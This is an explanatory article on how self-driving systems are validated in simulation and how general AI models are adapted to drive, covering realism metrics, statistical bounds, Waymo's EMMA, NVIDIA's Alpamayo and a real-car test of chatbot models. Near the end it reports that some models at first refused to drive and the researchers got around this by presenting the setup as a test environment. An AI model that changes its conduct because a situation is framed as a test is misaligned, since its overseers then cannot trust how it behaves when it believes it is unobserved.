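The most direct realism metric compares a recorded image with a generated copy, pixel by pixel. The size of the difference is a poor guide to its importance. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 high takes up about 0.01% of a high-definition image, so a copy that omitted only her would score almost perfectly. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel could change the score far more, with hardly any effect on driving.

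Engineers can compare the distances measured by simulated and real lidar pulses, but they also need to compare how many pulses return. Dark or shiny surfaces can fail to return a pulse, so a simulator that returns every pulse produces cleaner data than a real sensor and makes the perception system look better than it is.

A common measure for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained to recognise images turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the real and synthetic collections:

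FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

Here μᵣ and μₛ are the average lists for real and synthetic images, Σᵣ and Σₛ describe how the numbers vary and move together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better, and two identical collections get zero. FID doesn't need matching pairs of images, so it works for invented scenes as well as copies of real ones. However, Montali and colleagues point out that it reduces a dataset to one average and one measure of spread, so it isn't very sensitive to individual examples. A simulator could leave a pedestrian out of one image in a thousand with almost no effect on its FID.

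Safety testing depends more on whether the car's own perception network responds similarly to real and synthetic input. Engineers can run the network on a recorded image and its synthetic copy, then compare the results object by object, because matching totals can hide different errors. Suppose the network detects 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 950 in the copies. The copies are a good substitute if it misses the same 50 both times. But if it misses 50 entirely different ones in the copies, the results disagree for 100 pedestrians, and a simulated test would reveal the wrong weaknesses. An end-to-end model may not output a list of objects, so engineers can compare its planned paths instead.

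Such a comparison can expose differences that people don't notice, as it did with the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected. The result depends on the network, so a new release of the perception software needs a new comparison.

A simulated image can be compared with a real one only where the recording car drove. If new software steers a metre further left, the simulator has to generate the view from there, with no real image to compare it to. Engineers can partly check such views by leaving one of the car's cameras out of the data used to reconstruct the scene, then testing how well the simulator predicts what that camera recorded. But the cameras on one car are at most a few metres apart, so this test gives little evidence of how accurate the simulator is when the car has changed lanes or taken a different turning.

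## Can realistic simulation take the place of a guarantee?

Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, which Waymo would need about 25 years to drive at its recent pace. Simulated miles are much quicker, and Waymo already has tens of billions of them. Developers would like to use such miles in an argument with three steps:

1. The simulator is realistic.
2. The car rarely fails in the simulator.
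3. Therefore the car rarely fails on the road.

Suppose the car drives 10 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash. The 3/n bound then puts its simulated fatal-crash rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so this would be an excellent result. Whether it also holds on the road depends on what "realistic" means in the first step.

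### How close does the simulator have to be?

Let P stand for the probabilities of everything that could happen in a mile of real driving, and Q for the probabilities in the simulator. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here A can be any event, such as "a cyclist swerves" or "the car crashes". Since a crash is one of these events,

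P(crash) ≤ Q(crash) + TV(P, Q)

If the simulated crash rate and the distance are both small, the real crash rate must be small too, and the three-step argument works. Here is an example with three possible outcomes for each mile:

| Outcome | Road | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 97.00% | 98.00% | 1.00 |
| Hard braking | 2.90% | 1.95% | 0.95 |
| Crash | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

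For a list like this, the distance is half the sum of the differences, or 1 percentage point. The real crash rate is therefore at most 0.05% + 1% = 1.05%. This bound is correct but not very informative, because the real rate is only 0.1%.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. To show that a failure happens at most once in 100 million miles, the distance has to be below 0.000001%. If the distance is 1% and the car never crashes in simulation, the bound shows only that it crashes in at most one real mile in 100.

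Checking for such a small gap between the simulator and reality takes a lot of driving. Suppose a developer worries that the simulator leaves out one type of crash. To show with 95% confidence that this type happens less than once in 100 million miles, the developer would need to drive 300 million real miles without such a crash. That is more than the 275 million fatality-free miles in RAND's calculation, so checking the simulator would take as much driving as the simulation was supposed to save.

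An average realism score can't supply the bound either. WOSAC's test set has about 44,500 scenes of eight seconds each, or about 2,500 miles of driving at 25 mph. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of appearing in it. Even with unlimited test scenes, leaving out such an event would change the average score by no more than about a billionth, which is too little to show in published scores with three or four decimal places.

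Total variation is stricter than necessary because it also counts differences that don't affect safety, such as the colours of passing cars. If engineers compared only whether the car crashed, the distance would be the difference between the real and simulated crash rates, which is what they were trying to find out.

### What a realism score rewards

Cornelisse, a researcher at New York University, tested how WOSAC scores a driver that never makes a mistake. In scenes recorded without collisions or road departures, exact copies of the recorded paths scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.45. She then took the recorded paths from 5,000 random scenes and marked them all as free of collisions and road departures. This "superhuman" driver scored only 0.72.

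It lost points because the recordings contain errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% included a road departure. She thinks these are mostly labelling errors, since the dataset records ordinary driving. If the box around a parked car is slightly too large, for example, a passing car can appear to hit it. WOSAC treats the recording as the truth, so a simulated driver that avoids the false collision gets a lower score.

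The gap between 0.82 and 0.72 is larger than this effect, because the two scores come from different scenes. With weights of 25% each, removing the collisions and road departures should lower the score by about 0.25 × 4.2% + 0.25 × 16.3%, or 0.05. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the choice of scenes. Still, 0.05 is a large difference on a leaderboard where the top entries have similar scores.

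These errors also limit what comparing a simulator with the recordings can prove. If about 4% of recorded paths contain a collision that never happened, a simulator that matched the recordings exactly would still differ from real traffic by a total variation distance of at least 4%.

WOSAC's score also doesn't measure how serious a failure is, so a scrape in a car park counts the same as a crash at full speed. When Cornelisse added a collision at every moment of a single rollout, the score hardly changed.

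### Is the most realistic model the safest?

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured both realism and collisions for each model they compared. One was a version of SMART, which imitates recorded drivers, and the others learned by self-play. Some of the self-play models were also penalized for straying too far from a small sample of human driving.

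Each model drove one car through 10,000 scenes while everyone else repeated their recorded motion. Since recorded cars can't react, the researchers counted separately the collisions that the model's car caused:

| Model | Human driving used | Realism score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | none | 0.680 | 2.1% |

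SMART had the highest realism score but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the model in second place, so the score doesn't rank the models by safety. These results also don't show that realism makes a driver more dangerous, because the least realistic model had the most collisions.

Other research suggests that realism and competence improve together up to a point. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a model trained in Boston and adapted it to Singapore by self-play on a map of the city. The share of trips in which the car reached its goal rose from 42% to over 90%, and the model's WOSAC realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. But among the best versions from the end of training, those that reached the goal more often scored lower on realism.

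SMART's results are more worrying when it controls all the traffic, as it would in a simulator, with a collision rate of 6.1% in nine-second scenes. At 25 mph, human drivers have a police-reportable crash about once in four million nine-second periods. The simulator counts any contact between two boxes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but no difference in definitions could account for a gap that large. The self-play model with 30 minutes of human data had a rate of 0.2%, which is still thousands of times too high. The raw crash rate of such traffic is therefore a very poor estimate of the crash rate on the road.

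As Cornelisse acknowledges, Waymo built WOSAC to score simulated traffic, not to approve cars. A driver who never makes mistakes is a poor model of ordinary traffic.

This answers much of the criticism based on the superhuman driver. It doesn't deal with the labelling errors, because simulated traffic is worse if it reproduces false collisions. Montali and colleagues also list safety validation, through large numbers of random trials with realistic road users, among the most promising uses of simulation. That use requires a limit on how far a simulated crash rate could be from the real one, which a WOSAC score doesn't provide.

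### Comparing versions and finding failures

Simulation is much better at showing which of two software versions is safer, because many of its errors affect both versions equally. Suppose an old version crashes in 40 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins and a new one crashes in 10. If the simulator exaggerates both rates by the same factor, the new version will still crash a quarter as often on the road.

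This stops working when the simulator's errors favour one version. For example, if simulated drivers yield too readily, a version that merges aggressively may look safer than a cautious one.

Simulation is also good at finding failures. A single example, however unlikely in the simulator, is enough to show that a fault exists, and engineers can then reproduce it on a test track. They can therefore make the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic.

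*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate traffic scenes. Each time the model refines the vehicles' paths, the software adjusts them so that the vehicles move in physically possible ways and don't overlap. To produce dangerous scenes, it makes one car an attacker that tries to disrupt the car under test, while keeping the attacker's behaviour close to what the model learned from real traffic. The method produced five times as many near-collision frames, in which the time to collision was under three seconds.

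The adjustments raised the share of generated scenes that were physically and behaviourally valid from 32% to 72%. More than a quarter still contained something impossible or implausible, so engineers would have to check whether a crash in a generated scene could really happen. If the search found no crashes, that would not prove that none could happen.

### Estimating rare failures

When engineers know which rare event worries them, importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of simulated miles they need. They make the event much more common in the simulator, then give each result a smaller weight to compensate.

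Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of the car once in a million miles, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases. The rate of such crashes is one in 100 million miles. An ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion miles to produce 100 of them. Engineers can instead put a dropped load into half of all simulated miles and use this formula:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of simulated miles. For mile i, cᵢ is 1 if the car crashes into a dropped load and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the normal probability of that mile's conditions, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered simulation. In 20,000 simulated miles, about 10,000 contain a dropped load and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimate is

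(100 × 0.000002)/20,000 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million, as it should be. With 100 crashes, the random error is about 10%. Importance sampling has reduced the simulated driving from 10 billion miles to 20,000.

Oversampling doesn't reduce the difference between the simulator and the road. The one-in-a-million figure has to come from real data, and if the true figure is three in a million, the estimate is three times too low. The 1% depends on how well the simulator reproduces the car's camera images of a pile of loose timber. The estimate also leaves out every other kind of crash. Engineers can oversample only the events they have thought of, and before August 2025 those might not have included Waymo's school-bus fault.

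### How well do simulated results match real ones?

Regulators have rules about when a simulation is credible enough to use as evidence. A developer can start to show that credibility by running the same software in the simulator and on the road.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, tested six versions of its driving model both in simulation and in real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the simulator, which is based on a world model, a network that generates what the car's cameras would record next. The six versions ranked in the same order in both tests. The correlation between the two sets of results was −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. Xiaomi doesn't explain the minus signs, but presumably a high number is good in one test and bad in the other.

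Six versions would end up in the same order by chance only once in 720 times, so the simulator probably helps Xiaomi choose between them. But with so few versions, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also ran the test itself and doesn't give the results for each version.

Simulated rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong. If a simulator reported exactly a tenth of the real failure rate for every version, the correlation would be 1. *DREAM* (2026), a study of robot arms, found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates, although the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Underestimating success is fairly harmless, but overestimating it by as much would make a car look safer than it is.

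Other studies check only the simulated sensor data. *RealEngine* (2025) gave two driving models real and simulated versions of the same scenes, and the scores of their planned paths differed by about 1%. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans a model made from real and simulated images. The endpoints were a median of 15 cm apart, and the model's decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

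These are good results, but they are averages too. If a model made ten decisions a second, a 1% disagreement rate would mean one disagreement every ten seconds on average, and the disagreements might cluster in difficult scenes. *Beyond the Benchmark* also tested whether its simulator itself causes failures by running the recorded human path through 90 events. All 90 runs succeeded, which puts the rate of such failures below about 3.3% with 95% confidence.

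Many studies compare one kind of computer test with another instead of with real driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving models on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded scenes, and on closed-loop simulation in Bench2Drive. The rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but the model ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth on Bench2Drive. The older measure, distance from the recorded path, didn't reliably predict closed-loop results. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that errors on recordings are a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Giving more weight to errors in scenes where the model was uncertain improved the predictions, both in simulation and on a small-scale real-world platform.

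### Using simulation to need fewer real tests

A simulator can be useful even if its results are wrong, as long as its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the error on drives recorded both in reality and in simulation, then uses it to correct the results of a larger set of simulated drives.

Suppose a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 m over 100 real drives. The simulator gives an average of 10.5 m for the same drives and 9.5 m for 1,000 others. The simulator overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, so the corrected estimate for driving in general is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 m. The 10 m average was too high because those 100 drives happened to be easier than usual.

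The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried this on recordings from intersections. With 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, their estimate of the average closest distance was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, which is unusually high. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance, so a developer would still need about a fifth as many real drives as without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, they would need three quarters as many. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and simulation hardly helped.

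Luo and colleagues used distance to other vehicles and position in the lane, which can be measured on every drive. The method would work much less well for crashes, because if none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, there is no way to check whether the simulator simulates crashes accurately. The researchers say that their estimates of averages are only one part of validation, and that developers also need to measure rare, severe outcomes.

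### One model behind the driver, the simulator and the judge

Waymo's simulator is itself a learned model, and so is the software that evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, to three jobs. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic looks for bad driving. For each job, Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student" that is fast enough to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

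The Simulator can turn a compact description of the road and the objects on it into matching camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or time of day by typing an instruction. Waymo trains the Driver in these scenes by rewarding or penalizing its actions. The Critic searches recordings from real cars for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better response, trains the Driver on it, tests the result in the Simulator, and uses the Critic to check that the problem is gone.

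Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver and the Critic start from the same base model, so they could have the same blind spots. Suppose the base model represents a person lying in the road much as it represents a bin bag. The Driver may not brake hard enough, and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. The Simulator may also generate too few scenes of this kind for anyone to notice the problem.

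Even a modest overlap between the Driver's errors and the Critic's greatly increases the rate of undetected mistakes, as with a guard that shares the planner's perception. Suppose the Driver makes a serious mistake in one scene in 1,000, and the Critic misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are unrelated, one scene in 100,000 contains an undetected mistake. If half of the Driver's mistakes come from a blind spot that the Critic shares, about one scene in 2,000 does.

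Waymo hasn't said how often the Driver and the Critic make the same mistake. They probably don't share every error, since Waymo trains them for different jobs, and a Critic that reviews a recording can use what happened after the moment it is judging. Waymo's engineers also examine the most complicated cases, riders report problems, and crash reports from real roads don't depend on the Critic.

Xiaomi has a similar problem, because it trained and tested a driving model in the same world model. The trained model crashed in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the best model without this training. Although the test scenes were new, some of the improvement may come from learning the world model's quirks.

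Waymo wrote in an August 2026 post that driverless miles reveal new situations that simulations might "smooth over", and in an earlier post that no amount of simulation can replace those miles. The school-bus fault, for example, reached the road despite whatever simulations Waymo ran before that release.

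## How is a general AI model fine-tuned to drive, and how well does it drive?

Waymo uses its Gemini-based vision-language model (VLM) to help with unusual scenes. Recordings of ordinary driving rarely show a burning vehicle or a horse on a motorway, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of both. Developers hope a model trained on internet data will interpret rare scenes better than one trained only on driving recordings.

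A VLM outputs text, so it can't steer a car without some changes. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Waymo adapted Gemini to plan a car's path. The name stands for "End-to-end Multimodal Model for Autonomous driving".

### Writing a path as text

EMMA takes in video from cameras all around the car, an instruction from the navigation system such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It doesn't use lidar, radar or a detailed map. It outputs a list of future positions, seen from above and written as ordinary text. For a car driving straight ahead at 8 m/s, the output for the next two seconds might be (4.00, 0.00), (8.00, 0.00), (12.00, 0.00), (16.00, 0.00).

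Gemini produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. The probability of a whole answer O, given the written prompt T and the images V, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(O | T, V) = ∏ P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, T, V)

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded path, written as text, more probable. The correct answer is where the car went next in the recording, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

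Text is an awkward format for distances, though, because the training error depends on the probability the model gave each correct digit, not on how far off the answer is. Suppose the recorded position was 12.0 m ahead and the model writes one digit at a time. Answers of 12.9 and 92.0 each have one wrong digit, although the first is off by 90 cm and the second by 80 m. An answer of 11.9 is off by only 10 cm but has two wrong digits.

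Generating text is also slow because the model must run once per token. Ten positions of about ten characters each could take 100 runs. The alternative is a special vocabulary in which each token stands for a location or a movement, as in the traffic simulator SMART. Hwang and colleagues kept plain text to give every task the same format and make the most of Gemini's pretraining.

Other developers attach a separate motion decoder, a smaller network that turns the VLM's internal numbers directly into a path. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents a small open driving model, describes a problem with training such decoders. Suppose that at a fork, half of the recorded drivers passed 3 m to the left of the divider and half passed 3 m to the right. If training minimises the squared distance from the recorded path, the average error for a sideways position y is

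½(y − 3)² + ½(y + 3)² = y² + 9

This is smallest at y = 0, so the decoder learns to drive straight at the divider. A diffusion decoder can learn both routes and output one each time.

### Adding reasons

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Before planning a path, EMMA writes a description of the weather, time of day and road. It then gives the coordinates of the objects that could affect its driving, describes what each is doing and might do next, and picks one of 12 types of driving decision, such as keeping its current low speed.

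The drivers in the recordings never wrote down their reasons, so Waymo's software generates the training text. Existing perception and prediction models pick out the important objects, and Gemini describes the scene and how those objects are behaving. A simple algorithm then derives the driver's decision from the path the driver took next. The resulting explanation is plausible, but the driver may have acted for a different reason.

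Hwang and colleagues report that adding this reasoning improved EMMA's planning. They also found no significant difference between giving the reasons before the path and giving them after it, so when time is short the car could output the path first and skip the reasons. Because a path that comes first can't depend on reasons that come later, this finding suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the reasons, and less from working through them before each decision.

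### Rewards and a smaller copy

Reinforcement learning gives the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings alone don't provide. In a common version, the model generates several paths for the same scene, and software scores each one for progress, comfort and safety. Suppose four paths score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.65. Training makes the first three, which scored above average, somewhat more probable and the last much less probable.

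When Waymo trains its driving model this way in simulation, the scoring needs facts that software can check, such as whether the car's outline overlapped another vehicle's. This is one reason Waymo's model outputs a list of objects and lanes as well as a path.

The last step is distillation, the teacher-and-student training that makes Waymo's models small enough to run in a car. A recording shows only what one driver did, but the teacher gives a probability for everything the car might do, which tells the student more. A standard measure of how far the student's probabilities pₛ are from the teacher's probabilities pₜ is

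D = Σ pₜ log(pₜ/pₛ)

If the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.7 and "go" 0.3, and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.15. D is zero only when the two agree exactly. Waymo gives its student models the same structure as the teacher and says that distillation makes them scale much better, but it doesn't publish how much performance they lose.

### How good was EMMA?

Hwang and colleagues report that EMMA planned paths better than any earlier published model on the public nuScenes dataset, and had competitive results on one of Waymo's datasets. It could also do other tasks when given a different prompt. Given the prompt "detect every object in 3D", it listed each object's position, size, heading and type, with better precision and recall than the leading camera-based detectors. A single model trained on planning, object detection and lane-finding together did at least as well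 as models trained on each task separately.

These were open-loop tests, and nuScenes is a weak test of planning. In about three quarters of its validation frames, the car only has to keep going straight. Some models given only the car's own speed and position had errors about as small as those of complex models that also used cameras.

A model can have a low average error even if it never brakes for pedestrians. Suppose a model always predicts that the car will keep its current speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² for a pedestrian, the prediction will be wrong by 9 m after three seconds. If that happens in 5 frames out of 100 and the prediction is perfect in the other 95, the average error is only 45 cm. EMMA also receives the car's past positions as input, so a low error on nuScenes doesn't show how well it uses its cameras.

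Outperforming other published models also doesn't show how much EMMA benefits from Gemini's general training, because those models differ from EMMA in size, design and driving data as well. Isolating that effect requires training two copies of the same network on the same driving data, one starting from the general model's parameters and the other from random values. Ideally, both would then be tested in closed loop.

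Hwang and colleagues list three obstacles to using EMMA in a real car. It can't combine camera images with lidar or radar, which limits how well it estimates distances. Testing it in closed loop requires realistic simulated camera images, which take a lot of computation to generate. EMMA itself also needs more computing power than conventional models.

### Waymo's current design

The design that Waymo described in December 2025 partly addresses all three obstacles. Its sensor fusion encoder adds lidar and radar to the cameras. It outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can carry details missing from a list of objects. The VLM works from camera images. The encoder and the VLM both feed the World Decoder, which produces a detailed map as well as the car's path.

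Waymo compares the encoder to fast thinking and the VLM to slow thinking. At 15 m/s, a car travels 1.5 m during a tenth-of-a-second delay and 15 m during a one-second delay. It can't wait for a slow model before braking for a child, but it usually can before turning around because a vehicle is burning further up the road. In that example, the VLM's signal prompts the car to change its route, but the decoder still generates the path. EMMA's VLM, by contrast, planned the path itself.

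The objects and lanes describe the scene compactly, so Waymo's simulator can run many tests without generating every camera image.

Waymo hasn't published how long the VLM takes to respond, how often its signal changes what the car does, or how the car performs with the VLM switched off. Waymo's crash record covers the whole system, including the lidar and the validation layer, so you can't tell from it how much the VLM contributes.

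### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models rely more heavily on a vision-language model (VLM). Alpamayo 1, which has about 10 billion parameters, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and a diffusion decoder generates the path. In a car, NVIDIA's arbitration layer can choose the classical stack's path instead.

NVIDIA published Alpamayo 1's parameters and the code for running it. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA did not release the training method or the 80,000 hours of driving data, which it probably selected from more than a million hours. Outsiders can therefore test the finished model, but they can't retrain it without the general pretraining to measure the effect of that pretraining. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and, in August 2026, Alpamayo 2 Super.

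### General models with no driving lessons

Another way to find out what general training contributes is to test VLMs not fine-tuned for driving. *LightEMMA* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such models from five families on 3,908 frames from nuScenes. Each model got one image from the front camera, along with the car's speed and the curvature of its path over the past three seconds. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so it is zero on a straight road.

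The model first described the scene, then chose a general course of action, and finally gave six pairs of speed v and curvature κ, one for every half second. The software converted these into a path, updating the position (x, y) and the heading θ at each step:

x → x + v·cos θ·Δt

y → y + v·sin θ·Δt

θ → θ + κ·v·Δt

In one scene, a police officer was directing traffic through roadworks. The model planned to slow down, with speeds of 6, 5, 4, 3.5, 3 and 3 m/s. Each speed would last half a second, so the car would travel about 12 m.

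The table gives each model's average distance from the recorded path, in metres, over the first one, two and three seconds. The last column gives the time the third model in each family took to process one frame.

| Family | First model | Second model | Third model | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o, 5.0, 5.2) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 11.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet (3.7, 4.0, 4.6) | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 22.2 s |
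| Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3.0) | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.10 | 31.0 s |
| Qwen VL (2.0, 2.5, 3.0) | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 12.8 s |
| LLaMA (3.2 11B, 3.2 90B, 4.0 Scout) | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 44.6 s |

Qiao and colleagues conclude, correctly, that newer general models don't consistently drive better. Claude got worse with each version, while Qwen improved each time but started out much worse. The five models in the third column have an average error of 1.23 m, slightly lower than the 1.32 m in the first.

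The time per frame is a more serious problem. The fastest of the 15 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, took 4.5 seconds to plan a path that covered only three seconds. With any of these models, the period being planned for would be over before the model finished its answer.

The models also relied too much on the car's recent motion. Just after a right turn, many of them predicted another sharp right, even though the image showed a straight road with an obstacle on the right. Some of the other errors were due to missing information. In one scene, the models predicted that the car would go straight when the driver turned left, but their input didn't include the route.

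The test was open-loop and covered only the 15 general models. It didn't compare them with a driving-trained model, or even with a rule that keeps the car's speed and curvature constant, so the results can't show how much general training helps or how much fine-tuning would add.

### A Corolla and some traffic cones

In September 2026 the engineers Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler ran the closed-loop test reported in *DrivingBench*. They gave four newer general models control of a real Toyota Corolla's steering, accelerator and brakes on a course marked out with cones. Auto24's *Четыре AI-модели посадили за руль Corolla* describes a course of about 130 m in an empty car park. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake pedal and stopped the car if it got too close to a cone or the kerb.

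The models could view camera images, set a speed and steering angle for a certain time, or stop the car. The driver-assistance software openpilot turned their commands into movements of the steering wheel and pedals. Response time mattered because the car could keep moving while a model generated its next command.

Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, which let it learn from its earlier mistakes. Progress is how far the car got along the course while staying within 4 m of the centreline.

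| Model | Best progress |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. It drove 134.7 m in 5 minutes 22 seconds, averaging about 1.5 km/h, at a cost of $7.74. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place sans entraînement* reports that a human would have needed less than a minute.

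Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* reports that Astra sped up to 1.5 m/s on a straight section on its first run and reacted too late to the next bend. Its second run went better because it requested no more than 0.8 m/s and began turning earlier. The other models had more basic problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, incorrectly used a cone's colour to determine which side of the course it was on.

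According to Auto.cz, Astra looked at the road about once every five or six seconds, while openpilot's own driving model is designed to run 20 times a second. The car moved a little over 2 m between looks at its average speed on the course, and would have moved about 76 m at 50 km/h.

Ramabadran told Phonandroid that the AI companies were very unlikely to have trained their models to drive, and that the aim was never to show that connecting ChatGPT to a car is practical. Some models at first refused to drive, and the team got around this by presenting the set-up to them as a test environment.

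The test shows that at least one general model can guide a real car round a simple course without any known driving training. But Astra finished one of its two attempts, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The second attempt was on the same course as the first, so it doesn't show how Astra would do on an unfamiliar one. The test also had no fine-tuned version of Astra for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much general pretraining would add to a model that has been taught to drive.

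### A small model trained in a day

In November 2026 KE:SAI released a much smaller driving model that isn't built on a VLM. It has 68 million parameters, while Alpamayo 1 has about 150 times as many. Its inputs are two images from the front camera, taken one second apart, the car's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 m along the intended route. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with Alpamayo 1's 80,000 hours. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

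KE:SAI designed the training to stop the model from taking shortcuts. A model that knows its own speed may simply keep to it, and brake too late when the car in front slows down. A model that knows the route points may steer towards them even if one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore adds these inputs in stages:

1. The network learns to perceive the scene from camera images alone.
2. It gets the car's speed and a diffusion decoder, and learns to plan a path without any route points.
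3. It gets the route points, while the part that processes images stays fixed.

Even in the third stage, the software removes each route point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the training examples, so the model still has to rely mainly on visual input. KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computing, this order worked better than supplying the route points to the planner from the start.

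KE:SAI reports that the model outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. It also reports that the model matches the best published models trained only to imitate human drivers, using the same parameters on six benchmarks. That comparison excludes models that had further closed-loop training or were tuned for one benchmark.

KE:SAI ran the tests itself, and its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes. Those scenes were only 0.4% of the total, but they may have helped the model adapt to the simulator's images. KE:SAI has published the code, the trained models and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, so other researchers can check the result.

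The comparison shows that a model can do well in this simulator without starting from a VLM. It doesn't show that general pretraining is useless, because the KE:SAI and Alpamayo models also differ in size, driving data and training method. An average simulator score may also be a poor measure of how a model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle, which are the main reason for using a general model. KE:SAI claims a lead only over Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, not over Alpamayo 2 Super.

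## Does starting from a general model make a car safer, or harder to assure?

Public arguments about general models in cars usually mix three separate choices. A developer can start from a general model or train only on driving data. The design can be purely end-to-end or include structured parts that engineers can check. The car can rely on cameras alone or add lidar and radar.

Developers have combined these choices in different ways. EMMA started from a general model, was end-to-end and used only cameras. KE:SAI's small model is also end-to-end and camera-only but doesn't start from a VLM. Wayve builds end-to-end systems for cars with many kinds of sensor. Waymo's current cars have lidar, radar, a VLM based on Gemini and a separate layer that checks each path. A good or bad result for any of these systems could therefore come from any of the three choices.

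### What general knowledge adds

Developers want general models mainly for rare scenes, such as a police officer using hand signals at a collision. Waymo writes that its vision-language model gives the driving software semantic "hints" in such cases, but doesn't publish how often the hints are right.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested several fine-tuned vision-language-action models, which are VLMs that output movements as well as text, on scenes of this kind. The researchers took 66 scenes recorded in Germany and used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 planned an appropriate path in 15.4% of cases. Its path and its stated reasons were both appropriate in only 4.6%.

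Foutter and colleagues treat these figures as a rough signal of robustness, not a measure of driving ability, because the models had never trained on generated images and Gemini judged the responses. They also didn't test a model without general pretraining, which might have done worse. Still, what a general model has learned about fires and cyclists clearly doesn't ensure that a car built on it will avoid them.

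General pretraining might also reduce the amount of driving data a developer needs. In a small comparison, Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA on about six hours of nuScenes driving, once starting from Gemini's parameters and once from random values. The average error was 32 cm with Gemini's parameters and 37 cm without them. A much simpler network that received only the car's own motion, and no camera images, had an error of 35 cm. Without general pretraining, then, EMMA hardly learned to use its cameras from six hours of driving.

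A company with far more data might benefit less from starting with a general model. Hwang and colleagues built EMMA on two general models, Gemini and PaLI. On Waymo's own benchmark, the two versions' errors five seconds ahead differed by 12 cm, and by 7 cm after training on Waymo's internal planning dataset, which has about 203,000 hours. This suggests that the starting point matters less as driving data increases. But Hwang and colleagues don't report a version trained on that dataset from random values, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with no general pretraining would do.

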